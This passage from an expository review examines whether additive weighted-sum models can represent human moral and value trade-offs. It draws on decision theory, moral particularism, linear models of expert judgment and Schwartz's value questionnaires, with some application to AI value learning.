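In an additive model, a second adult adds the same number of points to both patients in the bottom row, so it cancels out. E's lead over F is therefore the same in both rows, and the model predicts the same choice in both. The allocator's choices are sensible, since children who have another adult at home lose less if a parent dies. But if the two questions come up equally often, an additive model will get half of them wrong, however much data the analyst collects.

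If the condition holds for every group of attributes, they are mutually preferentially independent. In 1960 Debreu proved that when at least three attributes matter, this is enough for complete, transitive and continuous preferences to have an additive value function:

$$v(x) = v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + \dots + v_n(x_n).$$

This point still confuses specialists. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, Dyer and Smith (2022) recount a disagreement over whether a published additive model also measured strength of preference. Smith asked whether mutual preferential independence wasn't enough to ensure additivity. Dyer agreed that it was, but thought the way the analysts had built the model still mattered.

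Two attributes need a stronger condition, because there is no third whose level could disturb the trade-off. Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved a theorem for this case in 1964. They assumed that a change in one attribute can always be offset by some change in the other. Neither attribute has to be measured beforehand, because both scales can be derived from the ranking of the combinations.

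Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, explains one version of the stronger condition, called the Reidemeister condition. Suppose an allocator is indifferent between the two patients in each of these pairs:

- 10 years and 1 dependent, or 6 years and 2 dependents
- 20 years and 1 dependent, or 14 years and 2 dependents
- 10 years and 3 dependents, or 6 years and 5 dependents

The first two pairs show that a second dependent makes up for a drop from 10 years to 6 and for a drop from 20 to 14, so the two drops must be worth the same. The third pair shows that going from three dependents to five makes up for the drop from 10 to 6, so it must also make up for the drop from 20 to 14. The allocator should therefore be indifferent between a patient with 20 years and 3 dependents and one with 14 years and 5 dependents. If not, no additive function fits. Morton's own example of a failure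 is a house buyer who would use extra space for parties after paying a low price. After paying a high price, the buyer would have no money for parties and would just have more to clean.

The functions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ can be curves. In the pairs above, six years at the top of the range are worth the same as four years lower down, so each additional year counts for less. Using a single weight per year also assumes that the function for years is a straight line.

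Curves can even turn some kinds of multiplication into addition. Health economists calculate quality-adjusted life years by multiplying the length of a life by a number for its quality. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding the logarithms of length and quality ranks lives in the same order, as long as both numbers are above zero. Morton points out that an extension of zero length has no value, however good the health would have been, whereas an additive model would still give it points for quality.

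### Why a weight needs a range

"Honesty matters twice as much as loyalty" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies how much honesty and how much loyalty are at stake. Suppose that for one person, the difference between lying under oath and telling the truth is worth 40 points, and the difference between abandoning a friend in danger and standing by them is worth 20. Over those ranges, honesty has twice the weight of loyalty. At the person's office, the worst possible dishonesty may be a flattering exaggeration, worth only 5 points, while betraying a colleague could still be worth 20. Loyalty then has four times the weight of honesty, even though the person's values haven't changed.

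In their 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa avoid the problem by asking the chooser about improvements. The chooser imagines an option with the worst level of every attribute and decides which attributes they would most like to raise to the best level. Analysts call the resulting weights swing weights. In *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, Parnell and Trainor (2009) quote this passage and several similar later warnings, and add that weights based on importance alone have no mathematical definition. But they found that their students would say they understood swing weights and then go back to judging importance.

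Experiments have found the same habit. Fischer (1995) compared three ways of asking for weights and found that when people rated importance directly, they did not adjust their weights to the attributes' ranges. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) reports that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires under both methods tested. The error was smaller when the weights came from a regression than when people stated ratios directly.

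If a person would have given honesty twice the weight of loyalty whatever the range, the analyst cannot tell which range the answer fits, if any, and so cannot convert it to predict choices over another range. Weights fitted to choices have an advantage because the options in the data have specified levels, but those levels can be vague. In Freedman and Toni's drug task, safety is "low", "medium" or "high", so the fitted weight measures the effect of moving from one of those labels to another. An analyst can't use it to work out how many extra cases of liver damage an AI model would accept for a more effective drug.

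The claim about honesty is safer when stated as a value trade-off. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to compensate for achieving less on another. For example, a person might be willing to tell a small lie to spare a friend serious embarrassment, but not mild awkwardness. A statement like this is less memorable than "twice as much", but it can be checked against a choice.

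### The balanced option

Even with the ranges fixed, a weighted sum cannot represent some ordinary preferences. Suppose a charity can fund one of three projects. The first scores 10 on health and 0 on education, the second scores 0 on health and 10 on education, and the third scores 4 on both. The charity picks the third because it does not want to neglect either cause.

No non-negative weights lead to that choice, unless both are zero and all three projects tie. If health has weight $a$ and education has weight $b$, the projects score $10a$, $10b$ and $4a + 4b$. The average of the first two scores is $5a + 5b$, and the higher of them is at least as large as the average, so

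$$\max(10a, 10b) \ge 5(a+b) > 4(a+b).$$

One of the lopsided projects always wins. A balanced project scoring 6 on both would win only if health had between 40% and 60% of the total weight.

The charity's preference may still be additive in Debreu's sense. If we add the square roots of each project's scores, the balanced project gets 2 + 2 = 4 and the others get about 3.2. The balanced project also comes first if we rank projects by their lower score, by 4 to 0. But a new project scoring 16 on health and 1 on education would beat the balanced project by 5 to 4 under the square-root rule and lose to it by 1 to 4 under the lower-score rule. The original choice therefore rules out fixed weights but doesn't show what should replace them.

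Recent AI research still uses fixed weights. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, represent each agent's values as a weighted sum and learn the weights from its behaviour in simulations of firefighting and of choosing a route through Shanghai. A weighted sum may be unable to represent a driver who always chose a route that was tolerable in every respect over routes that were each excellent in one respect and terrible in the others.

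### The additive fallacy

Many moral arguments also assume that a factor has the same weight everywhere. In 1975, the philosopher James Rachels relied on this assumption to challenge the view that it is worse for a doctor to kill a dying patient than to let the patient die. He described two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by while he dies. Neither man seems to have acted worse, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not in itself matter morally in the doctor's case either.

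Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to this kind of argument, which takes the weight a factor has in one pair of cases, here zero, and applies it to all the others. That step is valid only if an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor, which Kagan calls the additive assumption.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two of Kagan's objections. The first is that the same method also proves the opposite if we choose another pair of cases that differ only in killing and letting die. In a pair devised by Philippa Foot, a driver hurrying to save five people either runs over a man trapped on the road or drives past a man who needs rescuing. Most people think running over the trapped man is much worse. If both inferences were valid, killing would both be and not be worse than letting die. The second objection is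 that nobody has explained why the factors should be added rather than, for example, multiplied. If they are multiplied, a factor can make a large difference in one case and none in another where a different factor is zero.

Experiments that vary one factor at a time run the same risk. A researcher who changes only the number of dependents can accurately measure the weight of that factor for the patients described, but collecting more answers about those patients will not show whether the weight is the same for others.

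Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a view inspired by Kant on which happiness makes things better when the person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. One set of values that fits this view is:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 points in the top row and subtracts 2 in the bottom row, so no single weight for happiness can fit both rows.

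### Reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks reasons in general behave like this. On this view, called holism about reasons, the same fact can count in favour of one act, make no difference to a second and count against a third. Dancy's first example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is about belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The red appearance then gives no support at all to "red", which is different from giving some support that stronger evidence outweighs.

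Dancy argues that reasons for action work the same way. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason against it, but can be a reason for it if the aim is to protest against a law that interferes in private life. Having promised to do something is usually a reason to do it, but may not be if the person had already promised not to keep their next three promises. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is hardly a reason to do it.

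A reason can also get stronger or weaker without switching between counting for and against an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a remark's humour as a reason to make it. The humour counts when the audience will appreciate the joke, may not count if the joke is offensive, and may count for more if the mood is unduly sombre. In a numeric profile, the weight on humour would rise from zero to its usual value in the first case, fall back to zero in the second, and rise above its usual value in the third.

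Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples are not of ultimate reasons. A reply based on W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, also relies on the distinction between ultimate and derived reasons. Dancy's reason to go to London to see his son might exist today and not tomorrow, but only because it derives from a promise, and the duty to keep promises could stay the same. Crisp adds that some principles are hard to see as varying, such as the principle that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act.

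This can help someone building a profile choose attributes. "Keeps a promise" may have a steadier weight than "goes to London". But someone then has to judge which acts keep a promise, and for attributes like "is just" or "is considerate", those judgements may be as hard to predict as the choice itself.

Holism is also only the claim that reasons can vary from case to case, and Dancy accepts that some may never do so. An analyst therefore cannot infer from holism alone how badly fixed weights will predict. If a reason reverses direction in one of every hundred cases an allocator actually sees, ignoring this will lower accuracy by at most about one percentage point, though those cases may be the ones that matter most.

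### Writing the context into the attributes

One reply is to describe the attributes more fully. If promises made under duress don't count, the attribute can become "keeps a promise that was not made under duress". If promises to do something immoral don't count either, the attribute can exclude them too.

Dancy objects that this process has no obvious stopping point and that its result is no longer a reason. In his view, the fact that someone promised counts in favour of keeping the promise, and the absence of duress only enables it to do so. He may be right about reasons, but an analyst still needs to record whether there was duress, and the forecast will be the same whether duress is a reason or a background condition.

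The amount of data needed is a more serious problem. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 possible situations. An analyst who wanted 20 choices in each would need 20,480, and many situations would never occur. The more precisely each attribute is described, the less often it comes up again, so there is less past behaviour to learn from.

Brown proves that, taken far enough, this reply always succeeds, and the proof makes it clear how little that success is worth. Any values for whole cases can be written as sums if the analyst may choose the parts. For the four values in the Kantian table, these parts work:

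| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Not both virtuous and happy | −2 |
| Not both virtuous and unhappy | 0 |
| Not both vicious and unhappy | 2 |
| Not both vicious and happy | 4 |

A virtuous and happy person has every part except the first, so the total is 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The totals for the other three cases are also correct. But the analyst needed four numbers to reproduce four values, and had to know all four values first, so no values were left to predict. This is consistent with Brown's point that additivity by itself does not restrict the values of whole cases.

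*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about utility functions. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a sensible utility function might value apples more than oranges, but another could assign a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases and zero to everything else. Both fit the data, but only the first helps predict the next shopping trip. The paper argues that utility functions are useful in practice largely because people design them to be compact. Each condition added to an attribute reduces that compactness.

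### Adding interaction terms

A more economical reply is to keep the attributes and let the model adjust one weight according to another attribute. This takes an interaction term, which multiplies two attributes together:

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_{12}x_1x_2.$$

With virtue ($V$) and happiness ($H$) each coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, the Kantian values are $2 + 2V - 2H + 4VH$. The interaction term, $4VH$, changes the weight of happiness from −2 for a vicious person to +2 for a virtuous one.

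The same method can model the allocator who chose between E and F. Each year is worth 0.1 points, and each dependent is worth 0.4 points, or 0.2 if there is another adult at home. F leads by 2.2 to 1.9 without a second adult, but E leads by 1.7 to 1.6 with one. Unlike a separate number for every case, this model can score patients who were not in the data. For example, a fourth dependent in a home with two adults adds 0.2 points, even if no patient in the data had four.

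Ten attributes have 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three, so analysts who include every interaction will soon have more weights than they can estimate reliably from the data, and their predictions of held-out choices may get worse. Researchers have measured interactions among moral factors with the Moral Machine, an online experiment on self-driving cars, but it collected millions of answers. Researchers with only a few hundred answers have to choose a small number of interactions in advance, perhaps by interviewing the people whose choices they are modeling.

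There is a cheaper version, with a single extra constant $K$ that sets all the interactions at once. For two attributes it is

$$s(x) = k_1u_1 + k_2u_2 + Kk_1k_2u_1u_2,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ run from 0 to 1. A positive $K$ makes the values reinforce each other, and a negative one makes each matter less when the other is already high. But one constant applies to every pair, so this model can't represent someone for whom years and quality of life reinforce each other while dependents and a second adult do the opposite.

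The data also have to include the relevant combinations of patient characteristics. If every patient with three or more dependents has another adult at home, no method can recover how the allocator would treat a single parent of three. The analyst can still calculate a prediction for such a parent, but it depends entirely on the assumed form of the model.

Particularists, who deny that morality depends on principles, might say that no finite list of interactions would ever be enough. Berker argues in *Particular Reasons* (2007) that if no finite rule leads from the reasons to a verdict, it's hard to see what particularists could mean when they describe a reason as something that "counts in favour" of an act. If Berker is right, particularists who want to keep talking about reasons have to accept some finite rule, though it could still be far too long to estimate from anyone's choices.

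### Default weights with exceptions

Another option is to treat a weight as a default. "Pain is bad" can mean that pain is bad without any special explanation, but that there must be an explanation when it isn't. Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that generalisations such as "lying is wrong" are true under normal conditions, which may exclude a murderer at the door asking where a friend is, or a game in which bluffing is part of the fun.

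Using default weights with exceptions is probably closest to how people describe their own values, and it takes little data to start. An ordinary additive model supplies the defaults, and the analyst adds exceptions as they turn up. But exceptions are rare almost by definition. If one arises in 1 of every 200 cases, a thousand choices will contain about five examples. That may be enough to notice that the old weight does not apply, but it is too few to estimate a new one precisely.

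A bigger danger is that defaults can make a profile impossible to test, if the analyst can call every wrong prediction an exception. To prevent this, the analyst has to list the exceptions before the test and, as with a set of weightings, report how many choices the model leaves out.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that the list of exceptions must be manageable, because a wise person could judge new cases reliably only if reasons, and the conditions that defeat them, were finite in number and worked in regular ways. Their critics reply that practical wisdom may be less reliable than McKeever and Ridge assume, and can fail in completely new circumstances. Dancy's account of learning from experience requires less regularity. In his account, an experienced person who has seen a feature matter in one case knows that it might matter in the next and checks whether it does.

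Statisticians can do something similar by estimating an average weight for dependents and how much it varies from one kind of situation to another. In an unfamiliar situation, their model starts from the average but gives less confident predictions if the weight has varied a lot. This requires data from several kinds of situation, just as Andrews and colleagues need several domains to measure transfer error. A single questionnaire covers only one kind of situation, even if it records a thousand choices.

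### Weights without reasons

All three replies assume that the analyst knows which conditions to record. Kaj Sotala, a researcher interviewed by Creighton (2019) for *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?*, doubts that a utility function can identify them. "Utility functions describe behavior rather than the causes of behavior," he says. A driver may take a longer route to save money on every ordinary trip, but not while having a heart attack on the way to an emergency room. A model fitted to the ordinary trips would show the preference for saving money, but not when something else would override it.

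Zhi-Xuan and colleagues develop the same objection. They argue that unless we know the reasons for someone's preferences, we are unlikely to predict how those preferences extend to new options in ways the person would endorse.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are also dissatisfied with weights on attributes, although these at least show which attributes went with which choices. Many values are not directly observable features of an option. To judge whether an act is helpful, someone has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act brought them closer to doing it. The researchers therefore propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as the context allows, and then decides. Because the values are traded off in the second step, the trade-off can change with the context,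 and some options can remain unranked.

However, a prediction can be right without including reasons. An insurer can predict that young drivers will have more accidents without knowing why any of them crashed. Likewise, if an allocator's future patients resemble the past ones, two weights may predict the allocator's choices very well, whatever the allocator was thinking. Asking for reasons may not help either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that, according to some psychological theories, the reasons people give usually justify their actions rather than cause them.

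The two sides are also partly addressing different questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want predictions that the person would endorse. If an allocator unknowingly favours patients who live nearby, a profile that gives weight to distance will predict the allocator's choices better. But the allocator may be appalled to see that weight, and the profile is a poor guide to what an AI system should do on the allocator's behalf.

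Knowing someone's reasons helps more in predicting their choices when the new cases separate factors that always occurred together in the old ones. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a driver has avoided every toll motorway for years. She may dislike paying, or she may be frightened of driving fast. As long as every motorway charges a toll, both explanations predict the same choices, and no amount of data on her past trips can distinguish them. If the government then abolishes the tolls, she will start using motorways if she disliked paying, but stay on the back roads if she was frightened. Asking her why she avoided motorways, or asking her to choose between a free motorway and a free back road, might have shown in advance which explanation was right.

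## Linear models of expert judgment

Psychologists have been fitting weighted sums to individual experts' judgments since the 1950s. They describe each case by a fixed list of numbers called cues, which work like the attributes in a value profile. An expert rates many cases, and the researcher models the expert by finding the weights that bring the weighted sum closest to the ratings.

A researcher can check this model against the expert's own judgments of other cases, or against what the expert was trying to judge, such as a patient's actual diagnosis. A model can pass one check and fail the other. With a value profile, the researcher can usually check only against the expert's own judgments, because no later event shows which patient should have had the kidney. But the field's best-known results are about predicting true outcomes.

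### Predicting the expert's judgments

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, describes two people, Judge 15 and Judge 18, who each rated the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information. On profiles kept out of the fitting, the models' predictions correlated at 0.94 with Judge 15's ratings and 0.84 with Judge 18's. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.)

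Both judges rated the same profiles again several days later, which gives an estimate of how well any model could predict their ratings. Judge 15's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88 and Judge 18's at 0.84. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, a model's correlation with one set can't exceed the square root of those figures, or about 0.94 for Judge 15 and 0.91 for Judge 18. A weighted sum therefore predicted Judge 15's ratings about as well as any model could, but a better model might predict Judge 18's somewhat more accurately.

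Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the nine cues by how much each had mattered. Judge 18's points agreed closely with the fitted weights, but Judge 15's differed noticeably on three cues, even though the model predicted Judge 15's judgments almost perfectly. People can apparently follow a rule very consistently without being able to describe it. An AI model's report of which attribute decided its choice may be inaccurate in the same way.

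Hoffman also studied a counselling psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. The psychologist described a complicated method in which some scores mattered only in pairs and scores near the average hardly counted. Hoffman built a model with these features, and its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings. A plain weighted sum of the scores reached 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but warned against generalising from one person.

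Simple models have fitted many other judges well. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks, from weather forecasts to hiring (the version published in 2008 counts 249 tasks). On average, the linear models correlated at 0.80 with the judgments they were fitted to. The average correlation would probably be lower for new cases. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with only two or three cues.

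### Predicting the true outcome

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) analysed 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. The clinicians saw each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a linear model to each clinician's ratings. For the typical clinician, the model's predictions correlated at 0.77 with the clinician's ratings but at only 0.31 with the actual diagnoses. The clinician's own ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses, and 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinician they were modelled on.

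The models mostly kept their advantage on held-out patients. Goldberg fitted each model to a tenth of the patients, and on the rest it predicted the diagnoses more accurately than the clinician did 72% of the time. The test does not show how well the weights predicted a clinician's ratings of new patients.

A model can be more accurate than the expert behind it because it is perfectly consistent. Clinicians get tired or distracted and may rate the same profile differently on different days. The "lens model" equation separates this inconsistency from the expert's other strengths and weaknesses:

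$$r_{\text{expert}} = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{model}} = G\,R_e.$$

Here $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcome, $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum predicts the expert, and $G$ is the correlation between those two sums. $C$ measures any valid knowledge that the expert uses but the weighted sum leaves out. For Goldberg's typical clinician, $G$ was 0.68 and $R_e$ was 0.46, and their product is the model's accuracy of 0.31. Multiplying by the clinician's $R_s$ of 0.77 lowers this to 0.24, and the term with $C$ adds about 0.05, for a total close to the clinician's actual accuracy of 0.28.

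Replacing a judge with a linear model of their judgments improves accuracy less for experts than for novices. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) analysed 52 tasks and found that the models' correlations with the outcome were on average 0.07 higher than the judges'. The advantage was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10, so models of experts may have no advantage.

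When a model and a clinician disagree about a diagnosis, researchers can find out which was right, but they usually can't when the disagreement is about values. If a kidney allocator makes a choice that departs from the fitted weights, that choice may be a lapse of attention or a justified exception, so using the model's choice instead may remove something the allocator cares about.

### Equal and random weights

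In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested whether the judges' own weights deserved any credit for the models' success. For each of five sets of data, they generated 10,000 models whose weights were random except that each had the right sign. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports the average correlations with the true outcome:

| Outcome | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, held-out test |
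|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of students by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

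Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights, and equal weights did better than both every time. Equal weights also did better than weights fitted to the outcomes in three of the four held-out tests. The fitted weights partly reflected chance patterns in the sample, which equal weights avoid because they aren't estimated from it. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations per cue to do better than equal weights. The grades data had only nine students per cue, but the 861 psychiatric patients were enough for fitted weights to do clearly better.

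Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the comparison with 847 candidates for management jobs in three samples. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership, and then given an overall rating. The researchers compared different ways of combining the seven ratings by their correlation with supervisors' later ratings of job performance:

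| Method | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| One random set of weights for everyone (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Best weights, fitted and scored on the same data | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

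At Company B, the experts did about as well as a method that drew new random weights for every candidate. Each sample pooled the ratings of 23 to 30 assessors, so the result may reflect disagreement among assessors about what mattered rather than extreme inconsistency in each assessor's judgment.

Every correlation in the two tables is with the outcome, so these comparisons don't show that equal weights describe what the experts cared about. An expert can weigh the cues very unequally and be wrong. Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, found that the clinicians in the data Goldberg had used gave far too much weight to signs of pathology, compared with the weights that best predicted the diagnosis.

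### Why rough weights do well

Suppose the researcher standardises every cue, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let $R$ be the matrix of correlations between the cues. If one person uses the weights $w$ and another uses $v$, their scores for the same options correlate at

$$\rho = \frac{w'Rv}{\sqrt{(w'Rw)(v'Rv)}}.$$

Suppose a person weights three uncorrelated values 3, 2 and 1, and an analyst weights them equally. The two sets of scores correlate at (3 + 2 + 1)/√(14 × 3), or about 0.93. The analyst gets nearly the same scores despite missing a threefold difference between the largest and smallest weights.

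If the values are normally distributed, the two sets of weights favour the same option in a random pair with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$.

| Correlation between every two values | Correlation between the two scores | Pairs where both favour the same option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 94% |
| 0 | 0.93 | 88% |
| −0.4 | 0.68 | 74% |

Almost any positive weights produce a similar ranking when options that score high on one value tend to score high on the others. But when values conflict, so that a high score on one usually comes with low scores on the others, equal weights cancel out most of the differences between options, while unequal weights preserve more of them.

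In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) proved that equal weights generally lose little predictive accuracy. The proof assumes $k$ uncorrelated, standardised cues whose true weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Wainer calculated that weighting every cue 0.5 would reduce the explained share of the outcome's variance by $k/96$ on average. The correct figure is $k/48$, because the average squared error for each weight is 1/48, not 1/96. The expected loss with three cues is therefore about 6 percentage points rather than 3, which is still modest. Wainer advised scoring every cue so that higher values predict a higher outcome, and making sure that the cues correlate positively with one another.

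### Good predictions from the wrong weights

Because rough weights predict so well, successful prediction is poor evidence that a profile has the right weights. If someone's true weights are 3, 2 and 1 and the values correlate at 0.5, a profile with equal weights will predict held-out choices very well but be badly wrong about how much of the third value the person would give up for the first. Yu and Kuncel cite a proof by Niels Waller that, with three or more cues, infinitely many sets of weights predict almost as well as the best set.

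A linear model can predict well even when its form is wrong. In the ellipse experiment in Dawes's table, the experimenters gave each ellipse the value $ij + jk + ik$, where $i$, $j$ and $k$ are its size, shape and greyness. This formula consists entirely of interactions, but adding the three features with equal weights still gave a correlation of 0.97, because a higher level of any feature always raised the value. Goldberg's clinicians may be a real example. Linear models predicted their ratings well, but *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed the data and found that models fitted better when they took account of how widely a patient's scores were scattered.

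Hoffman called such models "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy, where two crystals can have the same chemical formula but different structures. Similarly, a model can reproduce a person's judgments without describing how the person reached them.

Weights can still be estimated from judgments if the cases are varied enough. The range of weights compatible with the data shows how precisely the judgments determine them, and a researcher can report this range alongside the model's accuracy. The range is wider when the cues are strongly correlated, because few cases have one cue high and another low.

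### When values conflict

In the mid-1970s, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties groups objected. Dawes describes how two psychologists, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on three criteria: the power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Because the policymakers couldn't agree on weights, the psychologists used equal ones. The city accepted the bullet selected this way, which stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to cause injury.

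The new bullet was better than the old one in both stopping power and safety, so preferring it did not require weights. But for eight of the bullets, no alternative was better in stopping power or safety without being worse in the other, so choosing among those eight did depend on the weights. Equal weights in effect made safety count about twice as much as stopping power, because the ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost interchangeable.

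Dilemmas consist of choices like the one among those eight bullets. A kidney allocator with any positive weights will choose a patient who would gain more years and has more dependents over one who has less of both. Researchers studying moral trade-offs tend to leave out such easy cases, which makes errors in the weights matter more. Stillwell and Edwards showed this by removing options that were worse than another in every respect. In the example with three uncorrelated values, one option is ahead on all three in a quarter of random pairs. Without those pairs, agreement between the weights 3, 2, 1 and equal weights falls from 88% to 84%.

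The drop is much larger if the profile comes from a setting where values go together and the new choices come from one where they conflict. In the example, the same wrong weights agree with the right ones on 94% of pairs in the first setting and 74% in the second, even though the person's values have not changed. People may also decide differently when values conflict. *Correlation, conflict, and choice* (1993) hypothesizes that they then use more of the relevant information and make more trade-offs. If so, weights fitted to choices where values go together may partly reflect shortcuts that people abandon when values conflict.

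## Value questionnaires and later behaviour

Researchers can ask people directly what matters to them instead of inferring their values from their choices. Value questionnaires cover general aims in life, such as pleasure or security, and do not require people to choose between options. Predicting a choice from questionnaire answers therefore always tests those answers in a new setting.

### From forty answers to ten scores

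The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that almost everything people value falls under ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is care for people close to you, and universalism is care for everyone. Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite. Power and achievement ("self-enhancement") are opposite benevolence and universalism ("self-transcendence"). Self-direction and stimulation ("openness to change") are opposite security, conformity and tradition ("conservation"). Hedonism falls between self-enhancement and openness to change.

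One widely used version, the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, consists of 40 short descriptions of people. Respondents rate each portrait from 1 ("not at all like me") to 6 ("very much like me"). Every portrait belongs to one value, and the raw score for a value is the average rating of its portraits. Researchers then centre the scores, which means subtracting the respondent's average over all 40 answers. Here are two invented respondents:

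| | Average of all answers | Benevolence, raw | Benevolence, centred | Power, raw | Power, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5.0 | 5.2 | +0.2 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Second person | 3.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 | 2.5 | −1.0 |

The first person rated benevolence higher, but the second has the higher centred score because benevolence stands out more from their other values. Centring removes the effect of a habit of rating everything highly, and it also fits Schwartz's theory. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) describes values as ranked by relative importance, because most acts serve some values at the expense of others. Going to church, for example, may express tradition and security but leave less room for pleasure and novelty.

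The drawback is that centring gives someone who cares intensely about everything the same profile as someone who cares mildly about everything. A negative score also doesn't mean dislike. The first person rated the power portraits 4 on average ("somewhat like me"), yet scores −1.0. An analyst who used the centred scores as weights in an additive model would predict that this person would turn down power even if they had to give up nothing to get it. The scores can serve as weights only if the competing options offer the same total amount of value, because adding a constant to every weight then leaves the gap between the options unchanged.

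Even then, the portraits leave out how much of each value is at stake, so the scores have the same problem as "honesty matters twice as much as loyalty". Researchers therefore rarely use them to predict particular choices. They usually test the weaker claim that people who score higher on a value do more of the things that express it.

### What the scores predict in people

*Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) reports three studies of common, recurrent behaviours. Stimulation and tradition values were strongly related to the behaviours that express them. The relation was moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

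Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain much of the difference. If nearly everyone feels obliged to help a friend who is moving house, people with low benevolence scores will help too, and the scores will hardly correlate with helping. Benevolence may still motivate those who value it. A forecaster could do well without the scores by predicting that everyone will help.

A later Russian study, also called *Values and behavior*, used a newer version of the theory with 19 narrower values. The researchers chose in advance a behaviour that should express each value. For 18 of the 19, the value correlated more positively with its own behaviour than with any of the others. The theory therefore predicts well which value goes with which behaviour, but all the correlations could still be small. Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*,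 describe the relations found in earlier research as usually weak to moderate. They propose that a value is more strongly related to behaviour among people who consider that value very important. If so, a single correlation for the whole sample understates how well the scores predict those people's behaviour and overstates it for everyone else.

Much of this evidence comes from people who reported both their values and their behaviour. Someone who likes to appear generous can exaggerate both, and centring corrects only the value scores. In *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, people who scored high on openness to change reported more good deeds and more bad ones. They may do more of both, or just be more willing to report them. Putting self-transcendence above self-enhancement did not predict reported prosocial behaviour.

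The same contrast did predict helping in a study that examined behaviour directly. In *Personal values and sustained attention as predictors of children's helping behavior*, Misgav, Shachnai and colleagues had 162 children aged eight and nine rank their values. Those who ranked self-transcendence above self-enhancement helped more.

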